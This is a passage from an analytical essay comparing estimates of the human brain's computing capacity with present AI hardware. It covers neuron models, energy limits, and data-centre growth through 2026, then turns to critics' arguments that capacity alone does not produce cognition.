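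The total also depends on how often synapses are updated. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens about once a second at most. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With steps of a millisecond, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, so even the simplest model would exceed the top of his range. He thinks the updates without spikes are an inefficiency that better engineering could remove.

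### How the figure grows with the detail

A neuron also combines its inputs, which determines whether it fires, and neuroscientists model this step at very different levels of detail. One of the simplest models uses a single operation every ten milliseconds. A model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich reproduces many firing patterns of real neurons and takes 13 FLOP per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or roughly a million FLOP/s per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, that is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this is more than enough to perform the brain's tasks and uses it as his upper figure for firing.

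Carlsmith's main doubt concerns dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. If dendrites only pass signals along, adding up the inputs is enough, but they can also combine signals in more complicated ways on each branch. He gives an argument, suggested by Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, that this requires little extra computing. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP and converting the sum into an output takes perhaps another 10, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are split among ten branches, each branch uses 110 FLOP to add its 100 inputs and convert the result, and the cell body uses another 20 to combine the ten results. The total is 1,120 FLOP, or 11 percent more. Because a dendritic tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, even the most elaborate dendrites would multiply the original total by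 about eleven.

That argument assumes that the computer processes every input at every time step. If it processes an input only when a spike arrives, as in Carlsmith's main calculation, the branches account for a much larger share of the computation. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second gets one spike per millisecond on average, which takes one FLOP to process. Updating 100 branches would take about 1,100 FLOPs every millisecond.

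The best evidence for a much larger figure comes from a 2020 preprint by the neuroscientist David Beniaguev and colleagues, published in a journal the following year. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed computer model of one type of cortical neuron responds to random inputs. They needed a network with seven layers. When they removed the currents produced by NMDA receptors from the model, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from those currents.

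Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add operations for every millisecond of the neuron's activity. Each operation counts as two FLOP, so one neuron requires 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and 10¹¹ neurons require 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This is 20,000 times the top of his range.

The brain's work may not require so much computing. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought a smaller network would probably be enough, and nobody knows whether the brain's performance depends on the timing of each spike to the millisecond. A system can also be hard to predict without being able to do useful computing. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but cannot do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a single neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits, which would avoid this problem. If the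 neuron could learn the task, that would be strong evidence for the larger figures.

Sandberg and Bostrom extended the scale much further in a 2008 study of brain emulation. The table combines some of their estimates, as Carlsmith reports them, with his figures for the neuron models.

| What the computer would model | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Each neuron as one simple operation every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
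| Each neuron with Izhikevich's model | 10¹⁵ |
| The activity of populations of neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁵ |
| Each neuron with the Hodgkin–Huxley model | 10¹⁷ |
| A network of spiking neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁸ |
| Each neuron with Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network | 2 × 10²¹ |
| The cells' metabolism (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²⁷ |
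| The random behaviour of single molecules (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism. The computing required at those two levels differs by a factor of ten million, and people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample of neuroscientists.

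Every row describes the same brain, so the estimates rise from 10¹³ to 10⁴³ because simulating it in finer detail takes more computing. Applying the method to a machine we understand shows how misleading this might be. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that it performed 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

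Counting synapses and spikes could overstate the brain's computing power in the same way. The brain may use many noisy neurons to represent one quantity that a computer could store as a single number, and some recordings suggest that the activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. But the V100 example shows only that an estimate can be far too high. Without knowing how the brain works, we cannot say which row of the table includes everything that matters, and a model that leaves out something essential will fail even if it needs little computing.

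### Limits from energy and communication

The brain's energy use sets an upper limit on the figure, regardless of how much detail is modeled. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Sandberg published a higher limit of 1.6 × 10²² in 2016, but he used less than half the energy per bit that the formula gives at this temperature.

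Carlsmith calls this the limit method. To turn the result into a cap on FLOP/s, we have to assume that the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP a computer would need to do the same work. This assumption is reasonable if the brain's useful work consists of ordinary computing steps that discard information, but it could fail, because a physical process can erase few bits and still take an enormous amount of arithmetic to simulate. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the cap, partly because several of the experts he consulted were confident in related arguments.

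The brain probably operates far below this limit. In 1998 the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy for the information they handle. If that holds for the whole brain, it processes roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits per second. This is similar to Carlsmith's range for FLOP/s, although bits and FLOPs are different units.

AI Impacts used a different measure, traversed edges per second (TEPS), which is how fast a machine can follow the links in a large network. Computer scientists use it to rate some supercomputers, and it depends mainly on how quickly data can move around the machine. AI Impacts multiplied the brain's estimated 180 to 320 trillion synapses by the 0.1 to 2 spikes each receives per second, which gave an estimate of 0.18 × 10¹⁴ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. In a small sample of computers, it found about 1.7 billion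 TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would be equivalent to roughly 10¹⁶ to a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

These results are higher than most of Carlsmith's range, even though both methods begin by counting spikes at synapses. They differ because Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, whereas the ratio between the two ratings implies about 600, the number of FLOP the computers in the sample could do in the time they took to follow one link. The brain may not have the same balance. If it is better at moving information than at arithmetic, a computer could match its arithmetic and still be too slow at communication. Carlsmith mentions this communication method mainly to encourage further work and has not checked the estimates.

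Moravec (1998) also estimated the brain's memory in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a chapter excerpt that repeats his retina calculation. He allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes in total. That is one megabyte for every MIPS in his estimate of the brain's speed, a ratio he said had held for computers throughout their history. He took the agreement as support for both numbers, but the figure of one byte per synapse was a guess.

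### A budget that is probably large enough

After interviewing more than thirty experts, Carlsmith found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain on any cognitive task. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Some machines already exceeded 10¹⁵ FLOP/s when he wrote. His percentages are personal degrees of confidence, and he warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He is a philosopher by training, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him were more sympathetic than average to low figures.

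The experts disagree partly because they place the burden of proof differently. Some start with simple models, which have had some success, and ask for evidence that a computer needs anything more, while others start with the full complexity of a living cell and ask for evidence that a computer can safely ignore any of it. Neither side can easily give the other the evidence it asks for, because so little is known about what most of the brain's circuits do. The starting assumption therefore has a large effect on the answer.

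All of Carlsmith's figures assume that somebody has the right software. They are also estimates of what would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. He compares the problem to planning a bridge when you have seen only one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but a better designer might need only half as many. Likewise, the brain's method works, but another might need less computing. Moravec's figure already assumed such a method. His 10¹⁴ instructions per second, spread over 100 billion neurons, come to 1,000 per neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was counting on efficient programs that would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

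Carlsmith finds that calling a computer "equivalent" to a brain is ambiguous. It might mean the least computation that could do everything a brain does by any method, but we can't determine that minimum from one working example, the brain itself. If the computer must also work the way the brain does, the answer depends on how close the resemblance has to be, and each row of the table above makes a different choice. The phrase could also mean the least computation for which engineers could actually find a program, which depends on their training methods as much as on the brain.

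The argument from hardware depends heavily on how a forecaster defines the brain's capacity. Suppose capacity means an amount of computing that is enough to match human cognition with the right software. Then the realisability premise, that some program on hardware of that capacity would match human cognition, is true by definition, but we can know that hardware has reached parity only if we know that the forecaster's number is large enough. If capacity instead means a count of events in the brain, such as spikes arriving at synapses, hardware parity is easier to check. But the realisability premise could then be false, because the count might omit something the brain needs. A forecaster who uses the count to announce parity and the first definition to infer human-level ability has changed the meaning of "capacity" halfway through the argument.

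Even if an estimate of the brain's computing power is correct, a computer with that much power would not be interchangeable with a brain. Moravec thought that a computer of 100 million MIPS could imitate a human, given the right program, but that no human could imitate the computer. He estimated that people do general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or one instruction per second.

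## Whether hardware must pass the target, and whether it has

Even if computers keep improving while the brain stays the same, their hardware will not necessarily match it, because a quantity can rise every year forever and still remain below a fixed level.

Suppose that the brain's capacity is 100 and a computer starts at 40. Its capacity grows by 50 percent in the first year, and the growth rate halves every year after that. The computer reaches 60, 75 and 84.4 in the first three years, but it never gets beyond about 95.4. If it grew by a steady 1 percent a year instead, it would pass 100 after 93 years. The crossing premise therefore depends on how growth slows, and on whether any ceiling is above or below the brain's capacity.

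### How long the wait is

If capacity doubles every *d* years, then after *n* doublings a present capacity of *C* has become *C* × 2ⁿ. Setting this equal to the target *T* and solving for *n* gives the waiting time:

wait = *d* × log₂(*T* / *C*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings from *C* to *T*. According to Moravec, AI programs typically had about 500 MIPS in 1998, and his target was 100 million MIPS. The target was 200,000 times larger, which is 17.6 doublings. He thought that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. At those rates, computers would reach the target in 2033, 2024 and 2015 respectively. His forecast of the 2020s therefore left room for growth to slow from its late-1990s pace.

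Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, spans a factor of 10,000, or about 13.3 doublings. At two years per doubling, two forecasters who disagree only about the brain could give dates about 27 years apart.

An error in the doubling time can change the forecast more because it multiplies the whole wait, and the doubling time depends on what the forecaster counts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The combined speed of the 500 supercomputers on the TOP500 list, a twice-yearly ranking, rose by only 4.4 percent in the six months to November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). At that rate it would take eight years to double. Going from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's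 range would take less than eight years at the first rate and more than a century at the second. Neither rate measures how fast chips improve. The first includes the building of larger sites, and the second is low partly because AI companies have been buying the chips.

### Reasons to expect a ceiling

For decades, engineers could lower a chip's voltage as they shrank its transistors, so each generation ran faster without giving off more heat per square centimetre. This stopped in the mid-2000s, when lower voltages would have made the transistors leak too much current. Clock speeds have risen little since. LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the TOP500 list, runs at 1.55 gigahertz, slower than a good desktop computer of 2002. It is fast because it has almost 14 million processor cores working at once. Adding cores takes more silicon and usually more electricity.

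The growth of AI data centres depends heavily on electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site doubles every ten months. Over 70 months, computing capacity would double ten times and power seven times, so better chips account for only about three of the ten doublings. Power can't keep doubling at this rate. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. If the record kept doubling every ten months, in a little under ten years a single site would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates.

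Money is another limit. The four largest American cloud companies spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, 84 percent more than the year before, according to Quartz (2026). They can't increase their spending at that rate for long either. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that memory and other components have also become hard to get, and that only 27 new machines entered the November 2026 Top500 list, the fewest in its history. The list's organisers attribute this to demand from AI companies, not to slower technical progress.

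### Why earlier warnings failed

Moravec's main reply to such arguments was that engineers had made them before. In the mid-1970s, when chips held about ten thousand components with details as small as three micrometres, experienced engineers warned that chips would soon stop improving. The details were already barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. The engineers also expected that random variation in the number of impurity atoms would soon spoil most components, and that chips would produce more heat than anyone could remove. Manufacturers switched to light of shorter wavelengths, placed the impurities more precisely and lowered the voltages, and progress sped up. Moravec notes that many of these solutions had sat in research laboratories for years, because the engineers who wrote the warnings were busy perfecting existing methods.

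In 1996 a new round of articles predicted that chip progress would last perhaps another decade. The cost of a factory was approaching a billion dollars, and transistors would soon be so small that electrons would leak through them by quantum tunnelling. Moravec replied that expensive factories reflected fierce competition, since cheaper ones could make the same chips in smaller quantities. He concluded that "where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way".

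Moravec was right that progress would continue, but the warnings about heat were partly correct, because voltages stopped falling about a decade later. The replacements that he and Kurzweil predicted did not arrive on time. Moravec expected components based on quantum interference to start taking over in the late 2000s. Kurzweil argued in 2002 that computing had moved through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and that three-dimensional molecular computing would be the sixth, in ten or fifteen years. Manufacturers have instead kept improving silicon transistors and have stacked memory chips.

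The failed warnings are therefore a reason to distrust the next one, but they can't show that there is no ceiling. Even if a ceiling exists, people will probably announce it too early several times before they reach it.

A better argument is that the brain, whatever its capacity, weighs about 1.3 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so no law of physics puts the limit for all physical systems below that capacity. This doesn't show that a factory could make something as compact, or at what price. But a computer doesn't have to be compact, because engineers can connect many chips. A limit on the single chip matters only if it makes the whole machine too expensive or makes it need too much power. Chips are also far from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Colossus 2 uses about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 8-bit operation, enough to erase roughly 150 million bits at the limit.

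The argument from the brain applies only to the brain's own capacity, not to the computation needed to simulate it at any level of detail. The highest estimate in the previous section, for simulating single molecules, was 10⁴³ FLOP/s. Even if each operation erased only one bit, using the least energy physics allows at room temperature, this would take 3 × 10²² watts, more than a hundred thousand times the power of the sunlight reaching Earth. If matching human cognition took that much conventional computing, the crossing premise would be false for any machine on this planet.

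### How the forecasts have done

Moravec's hardware forecasts have been fairly accurate. He expected the top supercomputers of about 2008 to exceed his estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and IBM's Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008. He also expected chips with more than 100,000 MIPS within a decade. Intel's Core i7-980X reached about 148,000 MIPS in 2010, two years late.

Moravec's best-known forecast was that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, before 2030. StorageReview's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Review* lists that graphics card, released in early 2025, at 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and $1,999. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, the card meets the target about five years early. Its price is twice the $1,000 Moravec had in mind, but American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so the two are about equal in real terms.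 The card's price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

Counting a FLOP as an instruction is generous, however, because a graphics card reaches its full speed only when it can do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Moravec made a similar distinction for Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 for anything else. He also thought a brain-scale computer would need 100 million megabytes of memory, about 3,000 times the card's 32,000.

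Kurzweil's forecast is doing worse. He expected the world's computers to overtake the 10²⁶ calculations per second of all human brains in the 2020s. According to ITPro, the largest AI data centres that Epoch AI knew of in November 2026 had the combined capacity of 15.8 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, an H100 counts as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which gives a total of 3 × 10²². Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The central estimate implies a world total of about 7 × 10²², which would have to grow about 1,500-fold to reach Kurzweil's figure. Ordinary computers would not close the gap, since even eight billion recent smartphones, at 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, would add less than 2 × 10²².

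The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year at the start of 2026. If the world's total AI computing power kept growing at that rate, it would reach Kurzweil's target of 10²⁶ in about 2034. But that target depends on his estimate for one brain. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain and today's eight billion people, AI hardware would match all human brains combined in about 2032. With 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain, it would already roughly match them.

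Forecasts over a year or two are much easier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with 100,000 for the leading sites in mid-2024. Epoch AI's later estimate is 1.475 million.

### Present machines and the brain estimates

A chip's speed depends on its numerical precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. With fewer bits, it can do more operations per second, but each result is less exact. Scientific simulations usually need 64 bits. Epoch AI believes most of the largest AI models are trained with 8-bit numbers, and developers may use only 4 bits to run them.

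Lowering the precision of the arithmetic greatly increases a chip's speed. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists 1.64 × 10¹² FLOP/s at 64 bits and 1.68 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits, about a thousand times as many. The card is therefore below the bottom of Carlsmith's range at 64 bits and above his middle figure at 4 bits. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations per second. That is twice the 4-bit figure because NVIDIA assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers in a calculation.

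The table compares several machines with four of Carlsmith's figures: the two ends of his range, the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s he thinks is probably enough, and the 10²¹ he thinks is very probably enough.

| Machine | Precision | FLOP/s | Highest figure passed | Price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 graphics card | 64-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | None | $1,999 at launch | 575 W |
| RTX 5090 graphics card | 32-bit | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ | $1,999 at launch | 575 W |
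| RTX 5090 graphics card | 4-bit | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | $1,999 at launch | 575 W |
| AMD MI355X data-centre chip | 64-bit | 8 × 10¹³ | 10¹³ | No public list price | 1,400 W |
| AMD MI355X data-centre chip | 8-bit | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | No public list price | 1,400 W |
| El Capitan supercomputer | 64-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ | $600 million project | 30 MW |
| LineShine supercomputer | 64-bit | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ | Not known | 42 MW |
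| Colossus 2 AI data centre | 8-bit | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 10²¹ | About $47 billion (estimate) | 1,246 MW |

The AMD figures come from dividing the speed of Lux, a new US government machine, by its roughly 4,000 chips, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The price of El Capitan is from Capacity Media's *El Capitan topples Frontier as a new exascale supercomputer leads the Top500*. The price of Colossus 2 is based on Epoch AI's rule of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment.

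The two supercomputer speeds were measured with Linpack, a test that solves a huge set of equations. The other speeds are theoretical peaks, which real programs don't reach. Even on Linpack, LineShine reaches only 80 percent of its peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

The figure for Colossus 2 is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements, and warns that the buildings at a site may not be networked together. If they aren't, Colossus 2 is several large computers rather than one. It would also fall below 10²¹ if a program could use only a third of its peak.

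If present plans hold, a single site could soon pass even the cap of 7 × 10²¹ operations per second set by applying the Landauer limit to the brain's energy use. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips at the start of 2028, or 7.3 × 10²¹ operations per second.

### Memory, bandwidth and energy

Operation counts leave out the work of storing data and moving it to the processor. The RTX 5090 can read 1.79 trillion bytes per second from its memory. A 32-bit number takes four bytes, so the card can fetch about 450 billion numbers in the time it takes to do 105 trillion operations. Unless the program uses each number more than 200 times, the processor has to wait for data.

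Supercomputers have the same problem. The list's organisers also run HPCG, a test that does much less arithmetic than Linpack for each number fetched from memory. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) results, LineShine leads with 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is 1 percent of its Linpack speed and well below the top of Carlsmith's range. El Capitan is four times as fast as the older Japanese machine Fugaku on Linpack but only 9 percent faster on HPCG.

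Brain models may resemble HPCG more than Linpack. A program that stores each synapse's weight in one byte and reads it whenever a spike arrives would have to read 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bytes per second, one for each arrival. That is 6 to 560 times the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth. Storage is also a problem. Carlsmith mentions that Izhikevich, whose neuron model appeared in the previous section, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store all the connections in his brain simulation. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

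Brains are usually thought to be far more energy-efficient than computers, but how much more depends on the estimate of the brain's computation. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists KAIROS, in Toulouse, as the most efficient supercomputer, with 73 billion 64-bit operations per second for each watt. At that efficiency, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes about 14,000 watts, nearly 700 times what a brain uses. AI chips working with 8-bit numbers are much more efficient. Colossus 2 would need about 430 watts for the same speed, not counting cooling, but that is still 21 times what a brain uses.

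At Colossus 2's efficiency, 20 watts, roughly the power the brain uses, is enough for 4.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If matching the brain takes less computing than that, AI hardware is already more efficient than the brain. If it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the hardware is about 2,000 times less efficient. Epoch AI's growth rates for computing and power imply that efficiency doubles about every two years. At that rate, closing a 21-fold gap, which corresponds to a brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would take around nine years.

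### Where hardware has reached parity

Measured by raw arithmetic at the precision AI developers use, hardware has passed every figure in Carlsmith's plausible range. At Colossus 2's efficiency and Epoch AI's prices, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of capacity in a large data centre costs about $16,000, and 10¹⁷ about $1.6 million. The claim that hardware has reached 10²¹ FLOP/s is less certain because it depends on estimates of a few giant sites and on how well their buildings work together. Hardware is still thousands of times short of the 10²⁵ FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for simulating the metabolism of the brain's cells.

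But hardware parity also requires memory and bandwidth, and a home computer with an RTX 5090 has too little memory. An MI355X has 288 gigabytes, so holding the 100 million megabytes in Moravec's estimate would take about 350 of them. Together they would perform more than 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second. Each can read about 8 trillion bytes per second from its own memory, so all 350 could read nearly 3 × 10¹⁵ bytes per second. That is enough for the highest rate of spikes above if most of the data can stay on the chip that uses it. On these figures, a cluster that fits in a single room has reached hardware parity across Carlsmith's whole plausible range, though it would use tens of thousands of times as much power as a brain.

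Such a cluster would cost roughly $30 million by Epoch AI's rule. Moravec thought nobody would use a supercomputer costing slightly less than that to imitate a human being, but AI companies now buy machines that cost a thousand times as much. The hardware is therefore available in the sense the crossing premise requires, though mainly to a few large companies. ITPro quotes an estimate that five American firms owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

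## Why equal capacity does not give equal cognition

A computer with the capacity of a brain still needs a program that makes good use of it. Włodzisław Duch, a computational intelligence researcher at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, made this point to Moravec in April 1998, in the same published exchange as the comments by Hanson and Sandberg. He was surprised at how much Moravec's paper emphasised speed, which he called "just one necessary condition", the other being "proper structure of intelligent machines". Japan's large fifth-generation project of the 1980s had also emphasised speed, measured in logical inferences per second, and in Duch's view not much came of it.

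Duch listed problems that he doubted speed would solve, including how to represent complex knowledge and how to give a machine common sense. He thought chess was relatively simple because a program can play it using a map of possible positions and rules of thumb for searching that map. He considered Go much more complex, and everyday thinking more complex still. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. It ran on far more powerful hardware than researchers had in 1998, but it also used trained neural networks to judge positions, so it met both of Duch's conditions.

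He didn't think that simulating the brain was an easy solution. Researchers could simulate a few spiking neurons well or many crudely, but the crude ones couldn't do the same job. Bigger computers have eased that capacity limit. But he also pointed out that researchers didn't know many of the connections between the brain's structures or what those structures did, and a faster computer can't supply that knowledge.

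Moravec replied that scale mattered much more than most AI researchers thought. "Could a mouse achieve human intelligence?" he asked. A human brain is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, but he estimated that AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times weaker than a human brain. On those figures, a mouse had 100,000 times the computing power of the machines that researchers expected to reason like people.

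This is a good explanation of why early AI disappointed, but it doesn't answer Duch, who had agreed that capacity was necessary. The mouse example suggests that a system with far too little capacity will fail however well someone organises it. Duch claimed that a system with plenty of capacity can fail too. To answer him, Moravec needed a reason to expect engineers to find the right structure. He argued that evolution had reached human intelligence by small steps that were each useful in themselves, so engineers could take similar steps, and they could also look at the biological answers. This argument supports the discovery premise, but it doesn't suggest that capacity would be enough without the right structure.

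How much useful work a computer does depends on how well its structure, in both hardware and software, suits the job. Moravec saw this in 1992 when he tried to run a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors linked in a grid. The program had to line up two separate grids of data repeatedly, and the processors lost so much time passing messages that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, even after trying half a dozen arrangements. His desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS. The obstacle in this case was the hardware's architecture, not the software.

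Other critics have made Duch's point in broader terms. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2008 remark that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." Pinker compared the singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence rapidly outgrows ours, to the domed cities and jet-packs predicted in his childhood, which never arrived. The comparison shows that forecasts can fail, but gives no reason why this one should. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had offered one in 2000, arguing that software does not improve along with chips and often becomes slower and more bloated as processors get faster. His argument applies mainly to large handwritten programs and less to programs produced by training.

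Capacity is also a problematic measure of intelligence. Capacity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of about 33 million in fifty years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad discusses the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents has grown by the same factor over the past fifty years. He asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for the claim to be true and still support the conclusions people draw from it. Operations can be counted, but it is very hard to say what 33 million times as much understanding would be.

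### A scrambled brain, a fast dog and a giant table

If capacity is a count of events in the brain, two systems can have equal capacity even if one thinks and the other does nothing useful. For example, suppose a human brain kept all its neurons and synapses and the same average firing rate, but every connection led to a neuron chosen at random. The same number of spikes would arrive at synapses each second, so Carlsmith's mechanistic method would still give an estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But the person could not read, and probably could not breathe.

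If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses could lead to any of its 10¹¹ neurons, the number of possible wirings would be a one followed by about a quadrillion zeros. A great many of these wirings must work, because no two people have the same one and nearly everyone can think. So we can't conclude from the number of possibilities alone that a working arrangement is almost impossible to find.

The instructions for building a brain are also much shorter than a full list of its connections. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so the list would fill about 460 terabytes, whereas the human genome contains less than one gigabyte. Genes can therefore encode only general rules for growing a brain, and learning has to supply much of the remaining detail. Engineers likewise start with random weights when they train an artificial network. If its synapses could still learn, the scrambled brain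 might recover some abilities, though nobody knows how many.

Unlike a scrambled brain, which has almost no useful organisation, a dog's brain is very well organised for a dog's life. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. Walsh borrowed the idea and concluded that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess.

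A dog's brain weighs about a twentieth as much as a person's. By Moravec's rule that computing power is proportional to brain volume, a dog's brain running a thousand times faster would have about fifty times the capacity of a human brain. It would still make the decisions a dog makes, only faster.

The fast dog example shows that speed lets a system do more of what it can already do. But speed is only one kind of capacity, and the dog gets no extra neurons or memory. The example also doesn't apply to a machine whose organisation can change. Vinge added that if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, "we might see something different". *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) replies to Walsh that powerful mental representations could let a machine quickly overtake humans in the quality of its thinking, and that brain emulation further weakens his argument. Both replies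 add better organisation to the speed, so they don't refute Vinge's point about speed alone.

Walsh grants that faster computers have helped AI by letting programs learn faster and from more data. In 2016 he expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and he used the example of the fast dog to argue against runaway growth in machine intelligence after that. Citing the example as proof that machines will never match people goes well beyond his argument.

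The philosopher Ned Block (1981) described a machine at the opposite extreme, which needs hardly any processing. Its builders store every sensible conversation of a certain length in a giant table. When someone types a remark, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply that comes next. It could converse convincingly with any judge, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence, because only the people who wrote the table had done any thinking.

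Nobody could build such a table, because it would be too large. Suppose there are only ten sensible ways to continue after each word. A conversation of 100 words could then go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Using the table, however, would take very little processing. If it branches at each word, a machine could find its place in about a hundred steps, which would take even a 1950s computer only a moment.

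Carlsmith defines a task only by its inputs and outputs, and by that definition Block's machine would reach cognitive parity in conversation. It would need far fewer operations per second than a brain, so a high rate of operations isn't logically necessary for parity. But its table replaces computing with an impossible amount of memory. Any machine that fits on Earth has to work out most of its answers from a much smaller store of facts and general rules. Its builders therefore have to find a compact way to organise those facts and rules, which is the problem Duch said speed would not solve.

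### Counting neurons in other animals

Elephants have more neurons than people but are not cleverer, so the total number of neurons does not determine how well a brain can think. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports about 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the usual human figure of 86 billion.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues used the isotropic fractionator, a method that turns brain tissue into a kind of soup. Researchers grind up the tissue in detergent until the cells break down and leave their nuclei floating in liquid. They dye the nuclei, count them in small samples under a microscope and scale the result up to the whole volume. They use an antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons to find what share of the cells are neurons. Herculano-Houzel's team divided half of one elephant's brain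 into 381 pieces, processed each separately and doubled the total.

Nearly all of the elephant's neurons were in its cerebellum. The researchers speculate that these neurons help control the trunk, which has no bones or joints and can bend in any direction. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) later used the same method on half a whale's brain. The table compares the two animals with the usual human figures. The human cerebellum figure comes from subtracting the figures for the other parts of the brain from the total.

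| Brain | Mass | All neurons | Neurons in the cerebral cortex | Neurons in the cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | About 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion | About 69 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | 251 billion |
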